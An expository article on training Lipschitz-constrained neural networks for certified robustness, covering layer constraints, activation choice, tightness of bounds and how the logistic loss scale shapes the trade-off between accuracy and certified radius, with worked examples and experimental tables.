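A soft-constrained network uses ordinary layers. At every step, the training program recomputes the product of the norms and includes it in the loss, either as a penalty or as a divisor of the logits. The constant need not be small. In the soft-constrained networks that Losch and colleagues trained with their own loss, the largest pairwise constant ranged from about 24 to 709, and the leads grew with it. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) uses a soft constraint because it added the least time and memory. This approach can cause numerical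 problems, though. The later LipNeXt paper reports that some values overflowed when this earlier design was trained on ImageNet in a 16-bit number format, which forced a return to 32 bits.

In a hard-constrained network, each layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 for every possible setting of the learned parameters. The product of these constants is then also at most 1 throughout training, so the loss can use 1 as a fixed bound. The constraint requires extra computation in each layer and narrows the choice of layers. A penalty that pulls the weight matrices towards a form with this property is not a hard constraint because, as Brau and colleagues point out, it does not impose a strict limit. The developer therefore still has to compute the norms.

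For a convolutional network of moderate size, a soft constraint requires less change to an existing training program than a hard one. A hard constraint is more attractive for a deep network, because when many layers slightly exceed their limits, the excesses multiply.

### A layer with a built-in limit

The almost-orthogonal layer of Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, is simple enough to give in full. The network learns an unrestricted matrix P. Before using it, the layer divides each column i by the square root of

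r_i = Σ_j |(PᵀP)_ij|,

the sum of the absolute values in row i of PᵀP. (A column of zeros stays zero.) The resulting matrix W has a spectral norm of at most 1. To prove this, take any vector v of length 1 and let w_i = v_i/√r_i, so that Wv = Pw. Then

‖Wv‖² = Σ_ij (PᵀP)_ij w_i w_j ≤ Σ_ij |(PᵀP)_ij| · (w_i² + w_j²)/2 = Σ_i r_i w_i² ≤ Σ_i v_i² = 1.

The first inequality uses 2ab ≤ a² + b², and the next step uses the symmetry of PᵀP.

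For example, let P have the columns (1, 0) and (1, 1). The rows of PᵀP are (1, 1) and (1, 2), with sums 2 and 3, so we divide the columns by √2 and √3. The singular values of the new matrix are 1 and 0.41, so the layer stays within the limit but shrinks some changes to 41% of their length. If the columns of P were perpendicular, the division would only scale each to length 1, and both singular values would be 1. Matrices that shrink changes make it harder to produce large leads, so training tends to make the columns nearly perpendicular. After training, the developer can store W, and the layer then takes no more computation to run than an ordinary one. A version for convolutions computes one factor per channel, and the amount of computation this takes does not depend on image size.

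Other designs use orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, or residual layers, which add a correction to their input. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2023) describes the following designs and the computing resources they need. A skew-symmetric matrix equals minus its own transpose.

| Layer | How it keeps the constant at 1 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
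| BCOP | Builds an orthogonal k × k convolution from 2k − 1 orthogonalised matrices | Orthogonalising the matrices at each training step |
| Cayley | Turns a skew-symmetric matrix A into the orthogonal matrix (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ | Matrix inversions that grow with image size |
| SOC | Applies the exponential of a skew-symmetric convolution as a truncated series | Several convolutions per layer, even after training |
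| LOT | Turns any matrix V into the orthogonal matrix V(VᵀV)^(−1/2) | Time and memory that grow with image size |
| CPL | Residual: x − (2/‖W‖²) Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b) | Two convolutions and a power iteration |
| SLL | Residual, with almost-orthogonal rescaling in place of ‖W‖² | Two convolutions |

LipNeXt (2026), which has reached the highest certified accuracies at most of the usual radii, changes the training update instead of the layer. An ordinary gradient step would leave an orthogonal matrix slightly non-orthogonal, so Hu and colleagues instead multiply the current matrix by the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix. This exponential is orthogonal, so the product is too. Because the steps are small, a few terms of the exponential's series are enough, and once per pass through the data the program replaces each matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal one. The method works for square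 matrices but not for convolutions, so LipNeXt shifts some channels by one pixel to mix information between neighbouring positions. Hu and colleagues proved that, with wrap-around edges, a single-channel convolution preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

### Why ReLU loses slope and sorting does not

Orthogonal layers preserve the length of every change, but the activations between them may not. A ReLU erases changes to negative numbers, which lowers the network's slope at each layer where this happens. The best certificates come from scores with slope 1 between the image and the boundary, but a ReLU network whose layers have norms of at most 1 cannot have slope 1 everywhere unless it is linear. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* proves this for every activation that acts on each number separately, never decreases and has a Lipschitz constant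 of at most 1.

The two-branch ReLU network needs layer norms whose product is at least 2 to compute |x|, so if each layer's norm is limited to 1, it can compute only |x|/2. This halves the leads without reducing the constant used in the certificate, so it also halves the certified radii.

The remedy is an activation that sorts numbers instead of erasing some of them. MinMax (also called MaxMin) divides a layer's outputs into pairs and puts the smaller number of each pair first. It only rearranges numbers, so it preserves the length of every small change. GroupSort does the same with groups of any size. To compute |x| with MinMax, a first layer of norm 1 can turn x into (x/√2, −x/√2), which MinMax sorts into (−|x|/√2, |x|/√2). A second layer of norm 1 subtracts the first number from the second and divides by √2, which gives |x|. The product of the norms is now 1, equal to the true constant.

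ReLU is a poor choice here because it makes the layerwise bound loose, though ReLU networks need not be steep. Splittgerber trained unconstrained networks to reproduce |x|. The ReLU networks had an average true constant of 1.15, but the layerwise product bound averaged 3.12. For GroupSort the averages were 1.01 and 1.62, so GroupSort reduces the gap but does not close it without constraints on the weights.

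### Standard attention has no finite constant

Transformers, the networks behind current language models and many image models, use attention layers, which replace each element of a sequence with a weighted average of all elements. The weights depend on products of the elements. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that the standard attention layer has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

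A sequence of three numbers, t, a and −a, shows why. In the simplest attention layer, the new first element is the average of the three numbers with weights proportional to e^(t·t), e^(t·a) and e^(−t·a). At t = 0 the weights are equal and the average is zero. If t rises slightly, weight moves from −a to a, and the average rises at a rate of (1 + 2a²)/3. This slope is 1 for a = 1, 67 for a = 10 and 6,667 for a = 100, so no single number bounds it for every a.

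Pixel values are limited, so attention has a finite Lipschitz bound on valid images, but Luo and colleagues note that this bound grows with the length of the sequence and the size of the inputs. Kim and colleagues proposed replacing the dot products with squared distances, which gives a finite constant. In their 2023 experiments, Hu and colleagues found no such alternative that could compete with their convolutional design, and in October 2026 Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with certificates at comparable radii. Attention is therefore a poor choice today for anyone who needs a Lipschitz certificate.

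### What belongs in L

The constant L has to cover every step from the pixels, where we measure the radius, to the logits, where we measure the lead. Programs often calculate L without the first step, input normalisation, which subtracts a mean from each pixel value and divides by a standard deviation. The subtraction does not affect L, but dividing by 0.2 turns a change of 0.1 into a change of 0.5, which multiplies L by 5. If the calculation leaves this step out, a reported radius of 36/255 is only 7.2/255 in the original pixel values. When the colour channels have different divisors, dividing the bound for the remaining steps by the smallest divisor gives an upper bound on L.

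Pooling layers summarise groups of neighbouring values. Taking the maximum of each group has a constant of 1 if the groups do not overlap. If they do, one value can be the maximum of several groups. With 3 × 3 groups spaced two pixels apart, a pixel can belong to four groups, and the constant rises to √4 = 2. Averaging separate groups of n values has a constant of 1/√n, so averaging an 8 × 8 map into one number has a constant of 1/8. Using 1 instead gives a valid but looser bound. LipNeXt takes the square root of the sum of squares, which has a constant of 1 and reduces slopes less than averaging does.

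Residual blocks compute x + g(x), and the simple bound on their Lipschitz constant is 1 + L_g, where L_g is the Lipschitz constant of g. This bound is exact only if g(x) can change in the same direction as x. If g(x) = −x/2, the block halves its input, so its Lipschitz constant is 0.5, but the bound is 1.5. Hu, Zou and colleagues therefore make g a single convolution and put the activation after the addition. Then x + g(x) is a single linear map, and power iteration can estimate its norm directly.

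The last layer is best handled separately. Losch and colleagues leave it unconstrained even in networks whose other layers have a constant of 1, and calculate a constant for each pair of classes from the difference between their weight vectors. Another practice is to scale each class's weight vector to length 1. The difference between two such vectors can have a length of up to 2, so dividing the lead by √2 can overstate the radius.

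### Tightness

Tightness is the largest slope found by a search, divided by the computed upper bound on L. A tightness of 100% would mean that the bound equals the true constant. Losch and colleagues start the search from 4,000 pairs of training images. For each pair, they measure how much the difference between two logits changes per unit of distance between the images. They then adjust both images over 1,000 optimisation steps to make this ratio as large as possible, and divide the largest ratio found by the bound for those two logits. Since the search can miss the steepest place, the true tightness is at least as high as the measured figure, and a low figure may partly reflect a weak search.

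On CIFAR-10, they measured a tightness of about 70% for soft-constrained networks with an earlier margin loss, and between 78% and 88% for three hard-constrained designs. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, a soft-constrained network reached 53%. Changing the loss raised this to 64%, and raised one of the CIFAR-10 networks from 71% to 80%, so tightness depends on training as well as on the layers. By the same measure, the ordinary network that Tsuzuku and colleagues analysed had a tightness of 2.5%.

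Suppose the bound on a pairwise constant is 2 but the true value is 1, a tightness of 50%. At the common target radius of 0.141, the program requires a lead of 0.282, so images with a lead between 0.141 and 0.282 are not certified, although they would be with the true constant. The loose bound already does harm during training, because a margin loss that uses it also requires twice the necessary lead, and the network may classify fewer images correctly as a result.

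## What the scale of the logistic loss does

Multiplying the logits of a finished classifier leaves its predictions and certified radii unchanged. During training, however, the size of the logits matters because the loss depends on it. Training programs can adjust it with a scale s, which divides the logits before the logistic function. With two classes, the loss for one example is then

ln(1 + e^(−y f(x)/s)).

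Standard software uses s = 1, which fails in two opposite ways. If nothing limits L, training can keep lowering the loss by making the scores steeper. If L is 1, even a correct prediction with the required robustness can have almost the same loss as a prediction that gives each of two classes probability 1/2.

### No limit on the Lipschitz constant

Béthune and colleagues illustrate the first failure with a one-dimensional example that has two training points, −1 with label −1 and 1 with label +1. The classifier is f(x) = Wx + b. By symmetry the best b is 0, so both points have an output margin of W, and the average loss is ln(1 + e^(−W)). This is 0.313 for W = 1, 0.0067 for W = 5 and 0.000045 for W = 10. The loss keeps falling as W grows, so no finite W minimises it. Minimising the loss therefore increases the Lipschitz constant, which is W, without limit, while the decision boundary stays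 at 0 and the certified radius of both points stays at W/W = 1.

The growth of L does no harm in this example, but a steep classifier can also have a low loss when its boundary is badly placed. The classifier f(x) = 100(x − 0.9) has its boundary at 0.9, only 0.1 from the second example. Its average loss is 0.000023, compared with 0.0067 for f(x) = 5x, whose boundary is ten times as far from that example.

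A network's Lipschitz constant L goes to infinity as its training loss approaches zero. For two training examples with different labels, both losses must approach zero, so one score goes to plus infinity and the other to minus infinity. L is at least the difference between the scores divided by the distance between the examples, so it goes to infinity too. A loss of 0.01 requires an output margin of 4.6. If two images of different classes are 72/255 (0.282) apart and both have this loss, their scores differ by 9.2, so L must be at least about 33. Each further tenfold reduction in the loss adds about 16 to this minimum.

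Since L cannot exceed the product of the layers' norms, at least one of those norms must also grow without limit. Béthune and colleagues observed that the largest spectral norm of any layer grew steadily in an ordinary convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, increasing fivefold over 25 passes through the training data. The network's accuracy on held-out digits exceeded 98% after the first pass and then stayed near 99%.

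The growth slows as training continues. In the two-point example, the derivative of the loss with respect to W is −1/(1 + e^W), so under gradient descent W grows roughly like the logarithm of the number of steps. At W = 10, the derivative is only −0.000045. Béthune and colleagues think that these tiny gradients, together with rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic, kept most researchers from noticing the divergence.

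### A Lipschitz constant of 1

If L is 1, an example's score cannot exceed its distance from the decision boundary, so an example at a distance of 36/255 scores at most 0.141. With s = 1, the model then gives the correct class a probability of at most 0.535, and the loss is at least 0.625. Giving both classes a probability of 0.5 results in a loss of 0.693, so classifying the example correctly with exactly the required robustness lowers the loss by at most 0.068, or about 10%.

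Enlarging a lead that is already sufficient also lowers the loss almost as much as correcting an error. Raising a score from −0.071 to 0.071 corrects an error and lowers the loss by 0.071. Raising another example's score by the same amount, from 0.141 to 0.282, lowers the loss by 0.063. Training may well therefore make an adjustment to the network that enlarges two such leads but misclassifies one more image.

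Losch and colleagues show the effect on a toy problem, two interleaved crescents of points. The crescents are 0.3 apart, so a classifier could get every point right with a certified radius of 0.15. They trained hard-constrained networks with 3, 7 and 25 layers, each with three settings of an added margin term. None of the nine networks had a certified accuracy above 90%, and all their boundaries were too smooth to follow the crescents. The difference between the two logits had a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the probability of the correct class at a distance of 0.15 from the decision boundary could not exceed 0.57.

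Béthune and colleagues partly blame the default scale for the poor accuracy that earlier papers reported for networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1. Their own network that memorised random labels also had a constant of 1, but they trained it with s = 1/256.

### Only L/s matters

A smaller scale and a larger Lipschitz constant have the same effect. We can write any score f with a constant of at most L as L · g, where g has a constant of at most 1. The loss depends only on f/s, which equals g/(s/L). Minimising the loss over scores with constant at most L and scale s therefore gives the same decision boundary and certified radii as using constant at most 1 and scale s/L. For example, L = 10 with s = 1 is equivalent to L = 1 with s = 0.1.

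The ratio s/L is the calibrated scale σ, a distance in the input space. Its inverse, L/s, is the greatest possible slope of the scaled logits. The table shows what different slopes mean for a two-class example 36/255 from the boundary, assuming the score rises as steeply as L allows.

| L/s | Probability of the correct class, if the example is on the correct side | Loss on the correct side | Loss on the wrong side |
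|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.535 | 0.625 | 0.766 |
| 4 | 0.638 | 0.450 | 1.015 |
| 16 | 0.905 | 0.099 | 2.358 |
| 32 | 0.989 | 0.011 | 4.528 |
| 128 | almost 1 | almost 0 | 18.07 |

Papers use opposite conventions for the scale. Béthune and colleagues multiply the logits by a temperature τ, so their τ is 1/s and a high temperature means a small scale. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) divide the logits by τ in the loss for *LiST*, a method for choosing L during training, so their τ is s. Temperature scaling after training also divides the logits by the temperature.

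The value of L/s also depends on the units of the input. In one experiment, Béthune and colleagues let pixel values run from 0 to 256 instead of 0 to 1. All distances are then 256 times as large, so a slope of 1 corresponds to a slope of 256 in the usual units. The default s = 1 can therefore be much too large for one training program and much too small for another, even if both networks have a Lipschitz constant of 1.

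The equivalence holds for the best possible score, but training can proceed differently. Doubling 1/s also doubles the gradient of the loss for logits near zero, and Béthune and colleagues halve the learning rate to compensate. A developer who changes only the scale may mistake the effect of a larger step size for an effect of the scale.

### Very large and very small scales

Suppose that L is 1 and s is very large, so that z = y f(x)/s is close to zero for every example. The loss then has the expansion

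ln(1 + e^(−z)) = ln 2 − z/2 + z²/8 − …

When z is small, only the first two terms matter, so the average loss is about ln 2 − (average of y f(x))/(2s). Minimising it therefore means maximising the average signed margin, which is the certified radius, counted as positive for correct predictions and negative for wrong ones. Even the default s = 1 is close to this limit for an example with a margin of 36/255, where the linear approximation differs from the true loss by only 0.0025.

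If the two classes are equally common, the largest possible average signed margin is half the Wasserstein-1 distance between them. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the smallest average distance we would have to move the examples of one class to turn them into the examples of the other. A score that reaches the maximum has the best average certificate, but it may classify badly. Béthune and colleagues prove this with points on a line. In one such example, 20 points of class −1 lie at 0, 4, 8 and so on, and 20 points of class +1 lie at 3, 7, 11 and so on. Moving each negative point 3 units to the right turns one class into the other with the least total movement. A score with the maximum average margin must therefore rise by 3 from each negative point to the positive point on its right. It can fall by at most 1 before the next negative point, so it rises by at least 2 from each negative point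 to the next. Because the classes alternate along the line, a score that keeps rising like this cannot separate them.

At best, such a score classifies 22 of the 40 points correctly, or 55%. Béthune and colleagues give 52.5%, but a score that falls by the full 1 in each gap can get one more point right. The accuracy approaches 50% as the number of points grows. The score's average signed margin is 1.5. The signed distance function of the correct boundary classifies all 40 points correctly, but its average margin is 0.55. A large scale thus gives more weight to large margins for some points than to correct predictions for the rest. It also leaves the threshold between the classes almost undetermined, because adding a constant to every score raises the margins of one class by as much as it lowers those of the other.

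As s shrinks toward 0, the maximum slope of the scaled logits, L/s, grows, and the Lipschitz limit gradually stops restricting the loss. If the classes are at least 2m apart, the distance-based score with constant 1 gives every training example a margin of at least m, so the average loss can be as low as ln(1 + e^(−m/s)). Each misclassified example among n adds at least (ln 2)/n to the average. Once s is small enough that ln(1 + e^(−m/s)) is less than (ln 2)/n, the score with the lowest loss makes no training errors. For 50,000 examples and m = 36/255, this happens when L/s is above about 79.

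A very small scale, however, removes the incentive for large margins. At L/s = 128, an example 9/255 from the boundary can have a loss of 0.011, so moving the boundary further away barely reduces the loss. As the scale approaches zero, the problem of unconstrained networks returns. Béthune and colleagues therefore describe an ordinary network as roughly equivalent to one with constant 1 and an infinite temperature.

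They also show the two limits on a toy problem in which each class consists of a large cluster, with 90% of the points, and a small one with the other 10%. The network fitted both clusters when s was small, but only the large one when s was large. Ignoring the small cluster may be desirable if it consists of labelling errors, but not if its points are rare but valid examples.

### The trade-off on CIFAR-10

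Béthune and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with Lipschitz constant 1 on CIFAR-10 at six scales of the loss. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, and they used no data augmentation. The last column gives the accuracy under a gradient-based attack of size 36/255.

| L/s | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 | Under attack at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
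| 0.25 | 40.6% | 37.0% | 33.5% | 29.7% | 39.5% |
| 0.5 | 45.0% | 39.8% | 34.8% | 30.4% | 43.4% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 43.3% | 36.2% | 29.3% | 48.2% |
| 2 | 56.8% | 44.6% | 33.0% | 23.1% | 53.5% |
| 4 | 62.1% | 42.9% | 25.5% | 13.1% | 56.8% |
| 8 | 62.8% | 30.8% | 10.0% | 2.0% | 52.5% |

The best slope is 2 for a target radius of 36/255, 1 for 72/255 and 0.5 for 108/255. Larger radii need a larger scale, and so a smaller slope, because the loss must keep falling farther from the boundary. Raising the slope from 4 to 8 added less than one point of accuracy but removed 12 points of certified accuracy at 36/255. The certificates also became looser as the slope increased. Certified accuracy was 2.5 points below the accuracy under attack at a slope of 0.25, and 22 points below it at a slope of 8.

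The gain in accuracy from a steeper slope also depends on the amount of data. With all 50,000 training images, the network with a slope of 8 was 12 percentage points more accurate than the one with a slope of 1. With 1,000 images, it was slightly less accurate (37.8% versus 38.5%). A steep network can fit more detail, but with so few training images, much of that detail did not generalize to new images.

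In another experiment, Béthune and colleagues plotted accuracy against certified accuracy for many scales and found that one rises as the other falls. At the accurate end of the curve, a network with only 0.4 million parameters reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They conclude that researchers should compare architectures by their whole curves, because one training run of each could merely give different points on similar curves.

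A developer can find such a curve without a separate run for every scale. In an experiment on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing images, 12 networks were trained at fixed scales, and then 1/s was gradually doubled or halved. The trade-off each network reached depended on its final scale, not its starting scale. Two networks started at 1/s = 1 and 1/s = 4 and both ended at 2. Their accuracies were 77.5% and 77.2%, and they gave the same prediction for 93.5% of the validation images. Networks that started with a high 1/s took longer to settle, so a developer has to change the scale slowly. Larger networks moved the whole curve towards higher accuracy and larger margins.

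Chiron and colleagues varied L and kept the scale s at 1, so L/s equals L. They trained a ResNet-18, a network with 18 main layers, using orthogonal layers and a fixed constant. Each row gives the average of three runs on CIFAR-10. Confidence is the probability that the network assigns to its predicted class. The attack is AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks.

| L | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Under attack at 0.5 | Average confidence minus accuracy |
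|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 47.5% | −23.0 points |
| 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 51.8% | −13.5 points |
| 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 46.1% | −3.2 points |
| 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 41.9% | +1.5 points |
| 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 32.8% | +5.5 points |

As in the earlier experiment, accuracy rises with L throughout, while certified accuracy peaks and then collapses. The default of L = 1 and s = 1 is worse than L = 4 on accuracy, certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, so it isn't a good choice even for someone who cares only about robustness at this radius.

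The last row shows how loose certificates can become. With L = 128, the network resisted attacks of size 0.5 on a third of the test images, but hardly any image had a certificate at 36/255, which is less than a third of that distance. Such a certificate requires a lead of √2 × 128 × 0.141 = 25.6 logits. If the correct class leads all nine others by 10 logits, the loss is only 0.0004, so training does little to enlarge the lead further. With L = 4, the certificate requires a lead of only 0.8 logits.

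### Why rescaling sometimes has no effect

An experiment by Losch and colleagues seems at first to contradict these results. They trained with GloRo, a margin loss for soft-constrained networks, and multiplied the logits by various fixed factors. The slope L/s of the trained network did not change, and the accuracies changed little or not at all. They explain that the optimiser can compensate for the factor.

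The optimiser can compensate for a change in s because L and 1/s are equivalent. GloRo's loss depends on the logits and the computed Lipschitz constant, and s rescales both. Suppose that training with s = 1 produces a network with L = 7. If we set s = 10, the optimiser can multiply the weights of the last layer by 10, which gives L = 70. The scaled logits, the ratio L/s, the loss and the certified radii are then the same as before. Any network that was best for the first scale has a rescaled copy that is best for the second.

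In Béthune and colleagues' experiments, L could not exceed 1, so the optimiser could not offset a larger s by increasing L. The two findings are therefore consistent, since L/s determines the result in both. The developer sets this ratio by choosing s when L is fixed, but when L is free, the loss and the data determine the ratio and s has little effect.

The optimiser may be able to cancel a change in s even in a network that counts as hard-constrained. If every layer but the last has a constant of 1 and the last is unconstrained, the optimiser can still change L by rescaling the last layer. In a soft-constrained network, s can regain some influence if the loss includes a penalty on L. With a penalty proportional to L², multiplying both s and L by 10 makes the penalty 100 times as large, so the rescaled network is no longer equally good. Before tuning s, a developer should therefore check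 whether anything prevents the weights from cancelling the change.

### Choosing L by calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. In the runs with fixed constants, networks with a small L were underconfident and those with a large L were overconfident. Chiron and colleagues therefore propose to choose the L at which confidence matches accuracy, and LiST (Lipschitz Scaling Training) searches for it during training.

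LiST sets aside 10% of the training images. After each pass through the other 90%, it finds the temperature T for which dividing the logits by T gives the lowest cross-entropy on the held-out images. A T above 1 indicates overconfidence. LiST then replaces L with L/T and sets the constant of each of the 18 layers to the 18th root of the new L. For example, if L is 40 and T is 1.1, the next L is 36.4. L stops changing when T is 1.

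One such correction would not be enough. For a trained network with L = 1, the best temperature was about 1/1.85, which suggests L = 1.85. But among networks trained with different fixed constants, the best calibrated had an L of about 32. The two values differ because temperature scaling only matches confidence to the L = 1 network's accuracy of 63%. Training with a larger L produces a more accurate network, which justifies more confidence and therefore a still larger L.

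L rises quickly at the start of training because the network is underconfident, then falls slowly once the network becomes overconfident. On CIFAR-10, runs that started from L = 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 all ended with values of L within 3% of one another, and Chiron and colleagues give the final value as 34.66. The search stops when L has varied by less than 0.1% over 30 passes, which happened after about 2,200 passes. The program then fixes L, returns the held-out images to the training set and trains for another 100 passes.

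The resulting network was 86.6% accurate. Its average gap between confidence and accuracy, measured within groups of predictions with similar confidence, was 0.8 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points for the best network with a fixed constant. But its certified accuracy at 36/255 was only 34.5%, while the same architecture reached 62.1% with L = 4. Chiron and colleagues acknowledge that matching confidence to accuracy does not maximise certified accuracy.

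To obtain more robust networks, Chiron and colleagues subtract an offset from the correct class's logit during training, which forces the network to give that class a larger lead. With an offset of 3, certified accuracy rose to 63.1% and accuracy fell to 76.9%, while the calibration gap was still only 1.2 points. The network with L = 4 and no offset had a similar trade-off, with 1.2 points more accuracy and 0.9 points less certified accuracy, but its calibration was much worse. However, they compared LiST only with networks without temperature scaling after training. Such scaling would probably have removed most of the L = 4 network's calibration gap without changing its certificates.

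### Limits of LiST

Chiron and colleagues prove that a calibrated L exists if the best temperature changes continuously with L, is below 1 for some small L and is above 1 for some larger L, because it must then equal 1 somewhere in between. The proof does not rule out more than one such L. It also assumes that small changes in L lead to small changes in the trained network, which nobody can guarantee for the usual training methods. The agreement between the four starting points supports this assumption, but only for one architecture and dataset.

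L also has to be recalibrated for each new task. The calibrated value was 25.0 for CIFAR-100 and 14.7 for Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 34.7 with 50,000 training images to 15.7 with 10,000 and 5.2 with 1,000. Training on 10,000 images instead of 50,000 lowered accuracy from 86.9% to 77.4% but raised certified accuracy from 25.8% to 37.6%. With fewer images the network made more mistakes, so calibration required less confidence and a smaller L, which happened to be closer to the best value for certificates.

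Returning the held-out images to the training set raised accuracy by only 0.02 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 points on Tiny ImageNet. Chiron and colleagues argue that this step cannot harm performance on new images, because more data lowers a theoretical upper limit on the gap between training and test results. Lowering this limit does not guarantee a smaller gap, so the measured gains are better evidence than the argument.

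The paper's certified accuracy for CIFAR-10 is uncertain. The main comparison gives 34.5% for LiST without an offset, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points over three runs. A second table gives 25.8% for what appears to be the same setting with all 50,000 images. Accuracy is almost equal in the two tables, at 86.6% and 86.9%, and the final L is 34.66 in both. The paper does not explain the difference of almost nine points in certified accuracy. The runs with fixed constants don't show which figure is right. Certified accuracy was 47.2% at L = 16 and 30.8% at L = 32, so if the trend continues we would expect about 29% at L = 34.66, between the two reported figures.

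## Setting the scale for a desired margin

LiST sets the slope L/s by calibration, which does not maximise certified accuracy. A developer who wants robustness at a particular radius can instead use the Calibrated Lipschitz-Margin Loss (CLL), which Losch and colleagues proposed in 2023. CLL calculates the scale of the logistic function from the target radius ε and a probability p. The training program also recalculates the scale whenever L changes, so the optimiser cannot cancel the scale by rescaling the weights.

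### From a radius to a scale

With two classes and a single score f, dividing by L gives the normalised score u = f(x)/L, which is a distance in the input space. Its absolute value is the certified radius. An example of class +1 therefore has the desired guarantee if u is at least ε, and an example of class −1 has it if u is at most −ε. A logistic function with calibrated scale σ turns u into the probability of class +1:

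h(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u/σ)).

To fix σ, we require this probability to be p at u = −ε and 1 − p at u = ε, the two edges of the margin. The function is symmetric, so either condition implies the other. The second one gives

e^(ε/σ) = (1 − p)/p, and therefore σ = ε / ln((1 − p)/p).

For example, if ε = 0.15 and p = 0.001, then σ = 0.15/ln 999 = 0.15/6.907 = 0.0217. The program divides the raw scores by s = σL. If L rises from 10 to 100 during training, s rises from 0.217 to 2.17, and the greatest possible slope of the scaled scores stays at 1/σ = 46.0. With the default s = 1, this slope would have risen from 10 to 100.

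Losch and colleagues call 1/σ the Lipschitz constant of the whole model, including the logistic function, but it is the Lipschitz constant of the scaled logits. The logistic function is never steeper than 1/4, so the probability in this example changes by at most 11.5 per unit of distance. 1/σ is still a valid upper bound, but anyone comparing constants between papers needs to know which one each paper reports.

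### The offset

This scale alone would not produce the desired margin. An example with a certified radius of 0.10, two-thirds of the target, already has a probability of 0.99 and a loss of 0.01, so training would hardly try to move it further from the boundary. Losch and colleagues therefore subtract ε from the normalised margin before applying the logistic function. The loss for one example becomes

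ln(1 + e^((ε − y f(x)/L)/σ)).

The table shows the effect for ε = 0.15 and p = 0.001.

| Normalised margin y f(x)/L | Probability of the correct class, no offset | Loss, no offset | Probability with offset | Loss with offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.15 (−ε) | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.000001 | 13.81 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| 0.15 (ε) | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.30 (2ε) | 0.999999 | 0.000001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

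The offset moves the midpoint of the curve from the decision boundary to the edge of the margin. The derivative of the loss with respect to the normalised margin is −(1 − q)/σ, where q is the probability of the correct class. At the edge of the margin, the offset increases the magnitude of this derivative from 0.046 to 23, which makes the pressure to enlarge the margin there 500 times as strong.

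The offset also lets CLL use steeper slopes than the best ones in the earlier experiments, because the loss vanishes only beyond ε, however steep the slope. The trained classifier does not use the offset, because it depends on the true label, which is unknown for a new image.

### One training step

The developer first chooses ε, p and a small penalty weight λ, and computes σ. For each batch of examples, the program then does the following:

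1. It updates the power-iteration estimate of each layer's norm and multiplies the norms to get L.
2. It computes the score f(x) of each example.
3. It calculates z = (y f(x)/L − ε)/σ.
4. It averages ln(1 + e^(−z)) over the batch.
5. It adds λL².
6. It updates the weights using the gradient of this sum, including the way L depends on the weights.

Suppose an example of class +1 has a score of 4 and L is 20. The normalised margin is 0.2, which exceeds ε by 0.05, so z is 2.30 and the loss is 0.095. If an update doubled the last layer's weights, the score would be 8 and L would be 40, so the loss would not change. The gradient in the last step therefore has to include L. If the program treated L as a constant, enlarging the weights would appear to lower the loss, although every certified radius would stay the same.

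The main loss does not depend on the overall size of the logits, so the penalty λL² is added to keep L from drifting upwards. In *Improving Trustworthiness of Deep Learning via Inspectable and Robust Representations*, Losch (2024) tried values of λ from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹ for a small network on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy was nearly the same between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁴ but dropped substantially outside that range. Losch attributes the drop at large λ to a loss of complexity and does not explain the drop at small λ. But shrinking the last layer lowers L without changing any normalised score, so even a large penalty does not rule out any decision boundary. A problem with optimisation or numerical precision seems a more likely cause of both drops.

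Some networks also needed the loss to change gradually during training. On Tiny ImageNet, the program multiplied L in the loss by a factor that rose from 0.01 to 1, so the scaled logits were at first up to 100 times as steep as in the final loss. On the crescents dataset, p fell from 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹². Losch found this faster than using the final value throughout.

### More than two classes

With several classes, CLL normalises each pair of logits separately. For an example of class y, let

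d_i = (f_y(x) − f_i(x)) / L_iy

be its lead over class i divided by the pairwise constant, so that the smallest d_i is the certified radius. Losch and colleagues give the correct class a scaled logit of −ε/σ and each other class one of (ε − d_i)/σ. Softmax is unaffected if we add the same number to all logits, so we can add ε/σ to each, and the loss becomes

ln(1 + Σ e^((2ε − d_i)/σ)),

where the sum runs over all classes i except y.

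The multiclass form has an offset of 2ε, twice the offset in the two-class form. With one rival class, the correct class has a probability of 0.5 when d_i is 2ε. Losch and colleagues prove that the multiclass form reduces to a logistic function for two classes, but the doubled offset makes it a different loss from their two-class form. With ε = 0.15, an example whose certified radius is 0.15 has a loss of 0.693 in the two-class form and 6.91 in the multiclass form.

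Each additional rival class adds to the loss. If two rivals have d_i = 0.30 and 0.35, their exponentials are 1 and 0.10, so the loss is ln 2.10 = 0.742. If all nine rivals in a ten-class problem are equally close, the correct class reaches a probability of 0.5 only at a distance of 2ε + σ ln 9 = 0.348.

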